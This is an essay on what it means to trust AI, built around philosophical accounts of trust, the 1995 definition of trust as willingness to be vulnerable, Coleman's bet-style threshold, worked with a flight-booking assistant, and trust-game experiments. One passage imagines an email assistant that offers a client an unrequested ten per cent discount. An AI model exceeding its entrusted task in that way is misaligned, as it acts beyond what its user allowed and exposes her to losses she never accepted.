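# Trust in AI as something users grant: willingness to accept risk, and what it requires of user scenarios

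## What are people saying when they say they trust something?

Trust is an attitude people take towards those they depend on for something they care about, when the outcome could be bad. Philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and economists have studied it for decades, mostly as a relation between people. The word now comes up constantly in discussions of artificial intelligence. The European Union made trust a guiding principle of the AI Act, its main AI law, but Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* (2025) that "trustworthiness" appears in only two of the Act's articles. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) criticises scholars and governments for often treating trust as a one-dimensional idea with an obvious meaning, and for hardly asking how the people expected to trust understand it.

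In management research, the usual definition of trust comes from Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who in 1995 described it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. By that definition, trust is an attitude held by the person with something to lose. Whether the definition suits AI depends on several distinctions that everyday speech blurs. Two situations illustrate most of them. In one, a mother goes out for the evening and leaves her four-year-old son with a sitter. In the other, a client asks a consultant when a report will be ready. The consultant tells her AI assistant, which has access to her email account, to answer, and she lets it send the reply before she has read it.

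### Who trusts whom, and with what

The mother is the trustor, the party who trusts and stands to lose if the trust is misplaced. The sitter is the trustee. Philosophers usually treat what is entrusted as a third part of the relation. Carolyn McLeod, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, cites the political theorist Russell Hardin's formula, "A trusts B to do X". Here, the mother trusts the sitter to keep the boy safe and get him to bed.

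In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier used the formula "A trusts B with C", where C is a valued thing rather than an action. The mother trusts the sitter with her son. The third term in Hardin's formula is a job, while in Baier's it is what the trustor could lose, and the two can differ a lot in size. The consultant's assistant has only the small job of giving the client a correct date, but the consultant has trusted it with the client's goodwill and any confidential material in the mailbox.

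Baier's version also explains how a trustee can fail by doing too much. She imagined a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. Even if he means well, he has not been a trustworthy babysitter, because nobody put the decoration in his care. Trust normally leaves the trustee some discretion. The sitter may choose the bedtime story, and may have to decide whether a cough needs a doctor. Baier thought that normal people can pick up the cues that show where this discretion ends. An assistant that gives the client the right date but also offers a ten per cent discount fails in the same way as the babysitter, because nobody asked it to set prices.

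People also say they trust someone without saying what they trust that person to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* calls this two-place trust and reports that most philosophers derive it from the three-part form. On their view, someone who trusts a neighbour with one thing after another eventually comes to trust the neighbour. Paul Faulkner instead takes the two-place form as basic, because an infant trusts its mother without any task in mind. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton add that hardly anyone would analyse Antony's love for Cleopatra as love for some particular quality of hers, and suggest that the same may be true of trust.

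The dispute matters little to the consultant, since she has a particular message to send. A person can trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after a daughter, and an assistant that handles scheduling well may be hopeless with an angry customer. Someone who says "I trust AI" hasn't specified the task, or who or what they trust. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues note that a chatbot's user might mean the company behind it, the competence of its developers, the tool itself or one answer to one prompt.

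### Why something has to be at stake

If the mother had a guarantee that the evening would go well, she would not need to trust the sitter. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues summarise a similar point by the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, that trust cannot arise out of nothing and nobody needs it when the situation is completely clear. Trust applies when past experience makes the future fairly predictable but still uncertain. The trustor is then vulnerable, meaning that she could lose something of value through what the trustee does.

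Monitoring, which means checking or constraining what the trustee does, reduces that exposure. Suppose the mother watches the sitter on a camera feed all evening from a restaurant across the road, ready to run home. She still depends on the sitter, but she has taken back much of what she handed over, and many philosophers would say that she trusts the sitter less. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme case, in which A trusts B to drive straight home from work but then secretly follows B's car the whole way. By doing so, A seems to stop trusting B.

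Nobody has established when checking starts to reduce trust. A text message at nine o'clock seems harmless, and so does extra insurance on a car lent to a teenager, which limits the parents' loss without supervising the driver.

Suppose an AI assistant drafts a consultant's email to a client and gets a date wrong. If the consultant reads the draft before sending it, she can fix the date in a few seconds. If she sends it unread, the client may find the mistake. The assistant is equally accurate in both cases, but she accepts a risk from it only when she gives up the chance to catch its error.

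### The other party's side

Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever is trusted. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, found that philosophy and psychology agree on at least this distinction. Each can exist without the other. Families may turn away a careful babysitter because of an unfounded rumour, and hire a careless one who is charming.

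Good evidence makes trust more likely to be well placed but doesn't guarantee it. McLeod distinguishes justified trust, for which the trustor has good reasons, from well-grounded trust, where the trustee is trustworthy. Baltes and colleagues give an example of each without the other. A user can justifiably trust a bad system if she has read excellent reports of its performance and doesn't know they were forged. Another user, with no evidence, happens to trust a system to the right degree, so his trust is well-grounded but unjustified. Neither user has warranted trust in the strict sense, which exists *because* the trustee is trustworthy on the matter in question.

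When a company makes its email assistant more accurate, the assistant becomes more trustworthy. The consultant may then trust it more, or she may never notice the change.

### Relying without trusting

Reliance means acting on the supposition that someone or something will perform. On Richard Holton's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, a person can rely on something happening even if she doubts it will, as long as she plans on the supposition that it will. People rely in this way on chairs, bus timetables and alarm clocks. When an alarm clock fails, its owner is late and annoyed, but the clock has not betrayed her. Many philosophers treat the possibility of betrayal as what distinguishes trust from reliance.

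We can also rely on people without trusting them. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier observed that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed in him, but he would not have let them down. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*, an introduction to the work of one of the main recent philosophers of trust, gives the example of relying on a gossiping friend *not* to keep a secret. If the friend then keeps it, they have not betrayed anyone's trust.

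"We can still rely where we no longer trust," Baier wrote. She was thinking of a local shop where someone had deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there, anxiously.

Some students seem to be in a comparable position with chatbots. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), researchers interviewed students and had them think aloud while evaluating answers from AI systems and human experts. The students relied more on the AI even though they trusted the experts more. They complained about the AI's made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but it was easy to approach and always available. One said AI was the only option for a student stuck at two in the morning. These interviews cannot establish how common the pattern is, but they do show that how much students use a chatbot is a poor measure of whether they trust it.

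*The concept of trust in interdisciplinary research on human-AI interaction*, a paper from the German research institute bidt, describes a similar case at work. An employee has to produce a promotional video by the next morning and doesn't know how. The employee generates a clip with an AI tool and uploads it to the company website under their own name. The upload exposes the employee to risk, so researchers would call it a trusting action. But the deadline may explain it as well as confidence in the tool does. Likewise, the consultant who lets her email go unread may think highly of the assistant, or she may be in a hurry to catch a train.

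### Distrust

Suppose a mother does not leave her son with the sixteen-year-old next door. She may have seen how the teenager drives and think him careless, or it may never have occurred to her to ask him. She distrusts him only if she suspects him of something.

Hawley insisted that distrusting someone is different from merely not relying on them. The University of St Andrews illustrates this with a table that nobody relies on to tell the time and friends whom nobody expects to buy champagne five days a week. It would be strange to say that we distrust the table, and unkind to say that we distrust the friends. A colleague left out of a project because she was busy need not mind, but she will probably feel hurt or angry if she learns that the others distrusted her for no good reason.

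Philosophers disagree about what distrust is, but several of its features are fairly uncontroversial. Most accept that it is possible to neither trust nor distrust someone, but impossible to do both about the same matter at the same time. People also tend to withdraw from those they distrust, and try to keep their distance even when they have to rely on them.

*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), an analysis of Reddit discussions, treats distrust as active suspicion with its own grounds, such as deception or potential harm, rather than as a low score on a scale of trust. The difference affects how one reads figures on use. A count of people who do not use automatic sending includes both a person who has never heard of it, and so has no attitude to it, and a person who switched it off after it quoted a client the wrong price and now distrusts it with prices.

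### One word in several fields

Researchers in different fields use the word "trust" to mean different things. Management scholars use it for the trustor's willingness to accept risk. Most philosophers look for what makes trust more than reliance, and they have not agreed on an answer. Economists often study what people do when money is at stake. Computer scientists tend to break trust down into measurable features of a system, such as robustness, privacy and fairness, which a philosopher would consider aspects of trustworthiness.

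In computer security, the word can have nothing to do with attitudes. Ross Anderson, in *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of his textbook, follows the US National Security Agency in calling a component trusted if its failure can break the security policy, and trustworthy if it won't fail. He describes an agency employee caught selling cryptographic keys to a foreign diplomat as "trusted but not trustworthy". Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, says more bluntly that trusted components are the ones that "can hurt you". He sees little harm in specialists defining the word as they like among themselves, but worries that the general public will take "trusted code" to mean code that they can trust.

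Baltes and colleagues found that software engineering research on AI coding assistants often equates trust with the likelihood that developers accept the generated code, even though many developers use these tools while doubting their accuracy. Some passages use the word in two senses. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how to measure trust and reliance, begins by defining trust as an attitude and a few sentences later uses "actual trust" to mean the system's trustworthiness.

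This confusion can lead researchers to misread surveys about trust. The standard questions ask people whether, in general, they think others can be trusted. *Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000) compared the answers with behaviour in a game played for real money. One player may send money to another, the experimenters increase the amount, and the receiver decides how much to give back. Sending money risks losing it, so sending is used as a measure of trust, and giving money back as a measure of trustworthiness. The survey answers predicted what receivers gave back much better than what senders sent. *Measuring trust* (Aksoy, Harwell and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with the original protocol and got the same result.

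The game has its own weakness, because it records only what players do and researchers must infer their attitudes. In *Using Experimental Economics to measure Social Capital and Predict Financial Decisions*, Karlan (2005) had clients of a microlender play a version of it and then followed their finances. Receivers who had behaved in a trustworthy way were more likely to have repaid their loans a year later. Players who had seemed more trusting as senders saved less and had more trouble with repayment. Karlan put "trusting" in quotation marks because these players might only have been showing a propensity to gamble.

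## What does it mean to define trust as willingness to accept risk?

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) tries to explain why one person in an organisation trusts another. American companies were then handing more work to self-directed teams, and a survey cited in the paper found that 27 per cent of companies used them in some part of the business. Managers cannot directly observe everything such a team does, so the paper argues that trust had to take the place of supervision.

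They define trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The trustor accepts this vulnerability because she expects the other party to "perform a particular action important to the trustor", and she accepts it "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" that party.

### The parts of the definition

Willingness is a state of mind, so a supervisor can trust an employee with an important account before handing it over, or without ever doing so. "An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" describes vulnerability, the prospect of losing something important, as its critical addition to an earlier account by the sociologist Diego Gambetta. For Gambetta, we trust people when we think they are likely enough to do us good, or at least no harm, that we would consider cooperating with them.

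The trustor also has to recognise the risk. A consultant who believes that her AI assistant never gets a date wrong may lose a client when it does, but she hasn't accepted that risk because she doesn't know about it. Under the 1995 definition, she is exposed to the risk but doesn't, strictly speaking, trust the assistant. This is awkward, because many people would consider her the most trusting kind of user.

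A trustor's expectation gives her a reason to accept risk, but people with the same expectation can differ in their willingness to do so. Two supervisors may both expect an employee to do well with an account nineteen times out of twenty, yet only one may be willing to hand it over. *Trust Motivation*, a paper on trust in organisations, argues that researchers have left this willingness unexplored, and that explaining it requires studying people's motives for trusting as well as their beliefs.

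The expectation concerns a particular action, so "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?". It also concerns an identifiable party whom the trustor sees as acting of their own will, which makes the definition hard to apply to software.

Under the clause about monitoring, the trustor may be able to check on the other party, but her willingness to be vulnerable must not depend on it. Suppose the consultant's email program lets her recall any message within a minute. She is willing to be vulnerable to the assistant if she would let it send replies she hasn't read even without the recall button, but not if she lets it do so only because she has the button.

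### Where the idea came from

The American social psychologist Deutsch wrote in 1958 that, as far as he knew, nobody before him had studied trust experimentally. He had checked half a dozen leading social psychology textbooks, and none listed the word in its index. *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) quotes the definition he used. By that definition, a person trusts that an event will occur if he expects it and acts on that expectation, even though he believes he would lose more if he were wrong than he would gain if he were right.

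Deutsch's definition already contains the risk and the expectation, but it differs from the 1995 definition in two ways. It makes the behaviour part of the trust, and it allows the expected event to be caused by either a person or an impersonal force. Deutsch and his successors studied trust mainly with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates, so a player who cooperates can be exploited. Researchers counted cooperative moves as trust and competitive ones as distrust.

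However, people also cooperate for reasons other than trust. Lewicki and colleagues point out that a player's moves may change because of a mistake or boredom, and that a researcher who sees only the moves will record this as a change in trust. In a later experiment, Deutsch led participants to believe that the other player was cooperative, competitive or out for himself. When participants thought the other player was out for himself, their choices depended heavily on the situation.

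By the 1980s other writers had begun to describe trust as an attitude instead of a move. In *Normal acts of irrational trust*, Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005) trace the later definition to Gambetta and to a 1982 paper by Cynthia Johnson-George and Walter Swap. Johnson-George and Swap suggested that a willingness to take risks may be one of the few things all trust situations have in common.

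In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, first published in 1988, Luhmann (2000) described trust as the way people deal with risks they could have declined. He observed that the word "risk" spread through the European languages only after the invention of printing, and took this as a sign that people had begun to see misfortunes as results of their own decisions instead of as fate or the will of God. In his sense of the word, someone who does nothing runs no risk. A parent can avoid the chance of a bad babysitter by staying at home, but then she gives up the evening out.

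Luhmann added a stricter condition, close to Deutsch's. He thought trust was possible only where the damage might exceed the advantage, because otherwise a person could calculate that the action was worth it. The sociologist James Coleman later wrote this calculation as an inequality. Mayer and colleagues did not adopt Luhmann's condition. Suppose a supervisor who gives an employee a £10,000 account could lose it, but could win a £50,000 account if the employee does well. Luhmann's condition would rule out trust here. Under the 1995 definition, the supervisor can still trust the employee, because a £10,000 loss is large enough to worry about.

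### What the definition leaves out

Much of the 1995 paper distinguishes trust from things that look like it, such as cooperation. An employee may work readily with a colleague he considers treacherous because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. The employee appears to trust the colleague, but he perceives little risk. People may also cooperate because they have no alternative.

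The 1995 definition conflicts with one of the oldest accounts of trust. Nickel and Vaesen (2012) write in *Risk and Trust* that Thomas Hobbes used "trust" to mean a rational confidence that others will cooperate in return, which people can have because a strong political authority enforces their promises. Under the 1995 definition, Hobbes's citizens may be cooperating without any trust, since the authority has removed most of what they had to fear from one another.

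Confidence is closely related to trust, and the distinction used here is Luhmann's. People go for a walk on a Sunday afternoon without considering that a car might leave the road and hit them. They know such accidents happen, but they neglect the possibility because it is rare and they wouldn't know what else to do. If it does happen, they blame something outside themselves, whereas the parent who hired the bad babysitter regrets her own choice.

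Luhmann thought that the same relation can change from confidence to trust and back. Elections can turn confidence in politicians into trust, at least for voters whose party wins, and trust turns back into confidence once people decide that their vote makes no difference. Seeing a doctor can involve either confidence or trust, depending on whether the patient thinks of it as unavoidable or as a decision. So whether something is trust depends partly on how the person sees her own options, which an observer cannot tell just by watching her go to the doctor.

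If trust is willingness to accept risk, predictability is not enough to produce it. When a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, his staff can predict his reaction perfectly, so they keep quiet. Predictability can therefore make people less willing to be vulnerable. Much research on the reliability of machines measures how well people can predict them, which on this definition is at most one ingredient of trust.

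A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it, because there is no other party for him to be vulnerable to. Deutsch's definition would allow trust in the rain because it refers to events. "An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" addresses the objection that the farmer trusts the weather forecasters by noting that they only supply information and do not control the weather. Farmers' views of the forecasters' accuracy affect how risky planting looks to them.

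That answer seems too quick, because a farmer can trust forecasters to forecast carefully even though they don't control the rain. If he plants because of a careless forecast and loses his crop, he loses it through something they did. The same is true of anyone who acts on advice, including advice from a chatbot.

### The 1998 definition

*Not so different after all* (Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues, 1998) compares how several disciplines use the word "trust" and proposes a definition that researchers now cite alongside the 1995 definition. It defines trust as a psychological state in which a person intends "to accept vulnerability based upon positive expectations" of what another intends or does, and it names risk and interdependence as the two conditions for trust.

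The two definitions agree on most points. Both describe trust as an attitude in which the trustor accepts vulnerability because of what they expect from the other person. But the later definition doesn't mention monitoring or a particular action, and it allows the expectation to be about the other person's intentions. A patient who expects her surgeon to mean well therefore fits the later definition more easily than the earlier one, which is about what she expects the surgeon to do.

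Rousseau and colleagues describe trust as a condition, not a behaviour such as cooperating or a choice such as taking a risk. They say it can cause such actions or result from them. For instance, someone who first uses a tool under pressure may come to trust it because she used it and nothing went wrong.

*Trust in Organizations*, Costa's review of the field, reports growing agreement on a definition of trust with two components, willingness to accept vulnerability and positive expectations of trustworthiness. Researchers can still measure either component and call it "trust". A questionnaire can ask people whether they think a colleague is competent and honest, or whether they would let that colleague decide something important without checking the decision. Two supervisors with equal expectations of a colleague but different willingness to accept vulnerability would get the same score on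 the first question and different scores on the second.

### The model, step by step

The 1995 paper also contains a model of how trust arises and what it leads to, which it illustrates with the example of a supervisor and an important account.

The supervisor starts with an impression of the employee. Earlier writers had proposed between one and ten qualities that make people seem trustworthy, and "An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" reduced these to ability, benevolence and integrity. A footnote mentions that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* has a similar list for what makes a speaker credible: intelligence, character and goodwill.

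Ability covers the skills that matter in a specific area, so an excellent analyst may be the wrong person to make the first call to an important customer. Benevolence is how much the employee seems to want to do the supervisor good for reasons other than his own profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that the supervisor finds acceptable. Consistency alone is not enough, because most people would not credit someone who consistently pursues profit at all costs with integrity.

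These qualities can vary separately, and lacking any one of them can undermine trust. In one of the paper's examples, a possible mentor is brilliant and honest but has no particular attachment to the junior colleague. She might hesitate to admit a mistake to him, since he could use the information in the company's interest and against hers. A kind mentor who doesn't understand the company's politics could also damage her career by telling the wrong person. The paper leaves some combinations open. If a manager cheats everyone else but is consistently generous to one employee, that employee has good evidence of the manager's benevolence but also good reason to worry about eventually being cheated too.

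Trust also depends on the supervisor's propensity to trust, the paper's term for how readily she trusts people in general. This matters most at the beginning, when she knows nothing about the employee. Later it can strengthen the effect of what she learns, so that the same good record reassures one supervisor more than another. The paper also predicts that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because a supervisor can learn of a newcomer's reputation before she gets to know him, and that benevolence matters more as the two get to know each other.

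These perceptions and the propensity produce a level of trust, which the supervisor compares with the risk she perceives in handing over the account. If her trust is greater, she hands it over, and if the risk is greater, she keeps it. In this model, handing it over is called "risk taking in relationship", a trusting action that actually exposes her to the risk.

In the model, once the supervisor sees what happens to the account, she decides what the outcome shows about the employee's ability, benevolence or integrity, and her trust changes as a consequence. Earlier writers thought that outcomes change trust directly. Sometimes people can get evidence about these qualities only by taking the risk. An employee who doesn't know whether a new manager cares about him may have to make himself vulnerable, on something like blind faith, to find out.

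Later research supports the first part of this sequence. Costa reports that a 2007 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, found that propensity and perceived trustworthiness each directly affected trust. Propensity mattered most when people had little information about the other party, and perceived trustworthiness mattered more in existing relationships. The meta-analysis also found that trust predicted risk-taking.

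But the model includes only the supervisor's perceptions of the employee's ability, benevolence and integrity, not whether he actually has them. She can correct those perceptions only by seeing outcomes, which also depend on luck. If the employee carelessly neglects the account and the client renews anyway, she will think better of him. The model can therefore explain when people trust, but judging when they should requires something else.

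### Why willingness costs nothing

Mayer and colleagues insist that being willing to take a risk involves no risk until a person acts on that willingness. A mother who is entirely willing to leave her son with his grandmother trusts her, even if she never leaves him there and so risks nothing. Costa calls it a confusion to define trust as risk-taking, since that mistakes trust for its consequence.

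Trust does not guarantee a trusting action, because the perceived risk may be too high or the occasion may never arise. The action doesn't prove trust either, since a person may act for lack of an alternative. The paper therefore recommends measuring the two differently. It calls for observed behaviour as the measure of the trusting action, because people's statements about what they would do measure the attitude. A supervisor who hands over an account and then telephones the client every afternoon has taken less risk than one who leaves the employee alone, so a researcher should score her monitoring in reverse, with more monitoring counting as less risk taken.

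To measure this willingness, they suggest a survey or a similar method. They admit that it is the hardest part of the model to measure, because being willing to be vulnerable is so close to being vulnerable. They also want to measure perceived risk separately, or control it in an experiment by offering participants a few choices that clearly differ in risk.

In the money game that Glaeser and colleagues ran, survey answers about trust were poor predictors of who sent money, but trusting actions people had taken outside the laboratory did predict it. This is not strong evidence against measuring willingness by survey, because the standard survey questions are about people in general and so measure what the 1995 model calls propensity. In that model, propensity is only one influence on trust in a particular person, and perceived risk affects whether that trust leads to action, so a weak link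 between the survey and the game is roughly what the model predicts. A fair test would be to ask each player how willing she was to be vulnerable to that partner, over that sum.

### What the authors changed in 2007

The original model covered one trustor's trust in one trustee within an organisation. In 2007, Schoorman, Mayer and Davis extended their model to groups and organisations as well as individuals, and stressed that trust need not be mutual. A supervisor may trust her staff more than they trust her, partly because she has seen their records and they have not seen hers.

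They also saw no need for a separate concept of distrust, because if trust is willingness to be vulnerable, its lowest level is complete unwillingness. Lewicki and colleagues describe a rival model in which trust and distrust are separate dimensions, so a person can have reasons for both as she comes to know more sides of someone. The single scale is simpler, but it may give a score of zero to both a user who distrusts automatic sending and one who has never considered it.

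### Comparing trust with risk

The weakest step in the model is the supervisor's comparison of her trust with the perceived risk. The comparison requires a common unit, which the model lacks. Suppose she rates her trust in the employee at 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the risk of handing over the account at 3.5 on a similar scale. Her trust is greater, so the model predicts that she will hand it over. If the researcher had used a scale from 1 to 7 for risk, the equivalent rating would be 4.75, and the model would predict that she keeps the account, even though her trust and her view of the risk are the same.

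One fix is to measure trust in units of risk. The researcher could ask her what is the largest account she would give this employee, and treat the answer as her level of trust. If she says £50,000, the model predicts that she will keep an £80,000 account herself. But this is close to asking her what she will do and then predicting that she will do it. It becomes a real test only if the researcher asks well in advance and then observes what she does with accounts she had not considered.

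The paper also gives a weaker version, in which risk-taking depends on both trust and perceived risk. This version does not require measuring the two in the same unit. It implies that, at a given level of risk, people who trust more will take the risk more often. The finding that trust predicts risk-taking supports this version, but it does not show that people act once their trust passes a threshold.

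Even with a common unit, the two sides of the comparison would be hard to separate. The 1995 model excludes all of the trustor's beliefs about the particular trustee from perceived risk, because they would otherwise count twice. An example from Nickel and Vaesen shows how difficult this is. A client who wants to hire a company to dredge a harbour without polluting it can study the dangers of the work, or can ask whether the company is competent and has a reputation to protect. Nickel and Vaesen treat these as two ways to decide whether to rely on the company, and think that one can stand in when the other is unavailable. In the 1995 model the client needs both, and the estimate of the danger must not depend on who does the dredging. Such an estimate might include the value of the harbour and the toxicity of the mud, but the chance of a spill depends largely on the company.

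The other example is an organiser of a protest group under a repressive government, who will go to prison if a recruit betrays her. The danger raises the trust she needs before she can invite anyone. It also gives recruits a reason to betray her, since they face prison themselves, and it attracts government agents who pretend to be sympathisers. She has less reason to think any given recruit trustworthy than she would in a freer country. Because the danger both raises the perceived risk and lowers her trust, a researcher who varied only the danger could not tell which had stopped her from recruiting.

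## Is trusting someone the same as making a calculated bet?

Some economists and sociologists avoid the problem of comparing trust with risk by expressing everything in one unit, usually money. They treat deciding whether to trust someone as deciding whether to place a bet. The person deciding considers how likely the trustee is to do what she trusts him to do, what she gains if he does, and what she loses if he doesn't.

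*The practice of trust* points out that Gambetta's definition describes trust in terms of probability, so it already has the form of a calculated bet. The trustee must be likely enough to act well for cooperation to be worth considering, but the definition does not specify how likely. Coleman's inequality, from his 1990 book *Foundations of Social Theory*, provides that threshold.

### Coleman's rule

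Let p be the chance that the trustee performs, G what the trustor gains if he does, and L what she loses if he doesn't. She measures both against what she would have had without trusting him. On average she gains pG and loses (1 − p)L, so trusting pays when the first is larger than the second. Coleman wrote this as

p/(1 − p) > L/G.

This rule is equivalent to p > L/(L + G). If her possible gain equals her possible loss, she should trust anyone who is more likely than not to perform.

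A woman is deciding whether to let her AI assistant book her flights. A correct booking saves her £15 worth of effort, and a mistake, such as booking the wrong day, costs her £300. L/G is 20, so the assistant needs to make more than twenty correct bookings for every mistake. This means that p must exceed 95.2 per cent, which is slightly better than nineteen correct bookings out of twenty.

She could also check each booking before paying. Suppose a check takes £5 worth of her time and catches 80 per cent of errors. When she catches one, she books the flight herself, so she loses only the £5. She loses the £300 only on the fifth of errors that she misses, an average of £60 per error. Booking with checks is worthwhile when 15p − 60(1 − p) − 5 is greater than zero, or when p is above 86.7 per cent.

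Each check costs £5 and, when the assistant has made an error, saves her £240 on average. She should therefore stop checking when 240(1 − p) is less than 5. This happens when p is above about 97.9 per cent, meaning the assistant gets fewer than about one booking in 48 wrong.

| Chance of a correct booking | Average result without checks | Average result with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −£48.00 | −£5.00 |
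| 90% | −£16.50 | +£2.50 |
| 96% | +£2.40 | +£7.00 |
| 99% | +£11.85 | +£9.25 |

At both 90 and 96 per cent, she does best by using the assistant and checking every booking. If she could no longer check, she would keep using the 96 per cent assistant but stop using the 90 per cent one. Under the 1995 definition, which requires willingness to accept risk whether or not she can monitor the assistant, she trusts only the 96 per cent assistant, even though she uses and checks both in the same way.

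The calculation depends on her estimate of p, and she may need a long record to make a good one. An assistant that is right 95.2 per cent of the time has nearly one chance in four of getting thirty bookings in a row right, so after thirty perfect bookings she still can't tell whether the assistant is accurate enough, though she might reasonably feel ready to drop the checks. The rule also relies on averages. If a £300 loss would leave her unable to pay her rent, she should count it as more than twenty times as bad as losing £15.

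### Why the other person might perform

Coleman's rule takes p as given. Hardin tried to explain why a trustor might think p is high, and he called his explanation encapsulated interest. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes it. I trust you, Hardin wrote, because I think it is in your interest to take my interests seriously, since you "value the continuation of our relationship". A babysitter who hopes to work for the same family every Friday has a reason to care whether the mother comes home to a sleeping child.

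Hardin's account is more demanding than Coleman's rule. Kant's neighbours could predict his walk very accurately, but he did not take it to help them set their clocks. They had no reason to think that he had made their interests part of his own, so on Hardin's account they relied on him without trusting him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a counterexample to Hardin's account of trustworthiness. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around so that he can daydream about having sex with them. He is trustworthy on Hardin's account, because he values the relationship and looks after most of their interests to preserve it, but the women would hardly agree if they knew why he employed them. The encyclopedia concludes that Hardin has described reliability rather than trustworthiness.

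Lawrence Becker complained more broadly that trust of this kind is just knowledge of other people and power over them. In *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, Henry Farrell calls this an oversimplification and repeats Hardin's answer to it. If I hold a gun to your head, I have power over you and know that you have an overwhelming interest in obeying me, but nobody would say I trust you.

The gun is a bigger problem for the simpler versions of the view. A robber can be almost certain that his victim will hand over her wallet, so p is very high and threatening her easily passes Coleman's test. The philosopher Karen Jones calls theories like Gambetta's "risk-assessment views". On these views, we trust people whenever we see little risk in relying on them, whatever their motives. She objects that such theories don't distinguish trust from mere reliance.

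A defender of the calculated-bet view can reply that it doesn't need to distinguish between feeling betrayed and feeling merely annoyed when someone lets you down. Hardin wanted a theory of trust to start from people's interests and explain how they come to cooperate, and the distinction may not matter for that purpose. This reply works only if the difference doesn't affect whether people cooperate, which experiments can test.

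### What a bet seems to leave out

Suppose the woman's brother had promised to book her flight, and she missed it because he couldn't be bothered. She loses £300, just as she would if her assistant chose the wrong day, but she also has a grievance against him. Baier thought that this possibility of betrayal separates trust from reliance. It arises, in her account, because someone who trusts relies on the other person's goodwill towards her, rather than on his selfishness or a habit that has nothing to do with her.

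Holton replied with the confidence trickster, a case Baier herself had mentioned. The trickster relies on his victim's goodwill to get her money, but he doesn't trust her. Zac Cogley answers that a trustor also believes the other person *owes* her goodwill, which the trickster doesn't believe about his victim. Jones at first proposed instead that the trustor expects the other person to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. This also explains why trust can be unwelcome, since people may well mind being counted on, though few mind being thought kind.

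Other critics deny that trust needs goodwill. A traveller can trust a stranger's directions without thinking he has any particular feeling for her. Jones tried to include such cases by broadening goodwill to include conscientiousness as well as friendly feeling, but she later gave this up because the word had become a "meaningless catchall" for any positive motive.

Not every kind of trust seems open to betrayal, either. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car even though they think he may well misuse it, because they hope the gesture will make him more responsible in time. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. If he comes home with a dented bumper, the parents may be disappointed, but they can't claim he betrayed their confidence, because they were never confident he would use the car well. Their decision fits Coleman's rule only if G includes the improvement in his character as well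 as what they gain from this one trip.

Holton's own account, in a 1994 paper, does not require any particular motive. He held that trusting someone means relying on her from the "participant stance", an idea he took from P. F. Strawson's work on resentment. This means treating her as a person who can deserve gratitude or resentment for what she does. A driver may kick a car that won't start, but on reflection she doesn't think it has wronged her. Holton's main example is a drama class exercise in which one person shuts her eyes and falls so that the others can catch her. She may have no settled belief that they will, and so no value of p to put into a formula. On his account she can still trust them, because she relies on them and would feel betrayed if they let her drop.

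Hawley thought this was not enough. In her 2014 paper *Trust, Distrust and Commitment*, she imagined a woman who often brings too much lunch to work and a colleague who gets used to eating her leftovers. He treats her as a person and may be grateful to her, but she doesn't betray him if she is hungry one day and finishes her lunch. Holton could answer that the colleague relies on her for lunch without being ready to feel betrayed if she leaves him none. That correctly counts the case as reliance without trust, but it doesn't explain why feeling betrayed would be out of place.

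Hawley explained that she had never committed to feeding him. On her account, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. A table has no commitments, so nobody distrusts it for failing to tell the time.

But pedestrians trust strangers not to push them into the road, even though the strangers have promised nothing. Hawley answered that commitments need not be promises, since people also acquire them from roles and conventions, sometimes without wanting them. Her account then risks the problem Jones found with goodwill, because the more things count as commitments, the less the idea of commitment explains about trust.

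None of these accounts has won general agreement. In *The Value of Trust*, Simpson (2023) argues that trust takes several forms, in which case a theory could be right about one and wrong about another. He also thinks that trust should normally follow the evidence. If so, even a trustor who isn't making a bet has reason to care about p.

### People and lotteries

If trusting someone were simply a bet, people would treat a stranger and a lottery alike when the odds and prizes were the same. Most experiments on this question use versions of the money game that Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995. In that experiment, each of 32 senders had $10 and could pass any part of it to an anonymous receiver in another room, and the experimenters tripled the amount passed.

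Thirty of the 32 senders sent some of their $10, although a sender who expected receivers to be purely selfish would have kept it all. On average, senders sent $5.16 and got back $4.66, so as a bet, sending money was slightly worse than keeping it.

Some evidence suggests that people do calculate. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes an experiment in which Chris Snijders and Gideon Keren varied the payoffs of a similar game. Coleman's threshold, L/(L + G), strongly affected whether people trusted. So did the size of the trustee's temptation to keep the money, as one would expect if trustors were estimating p.

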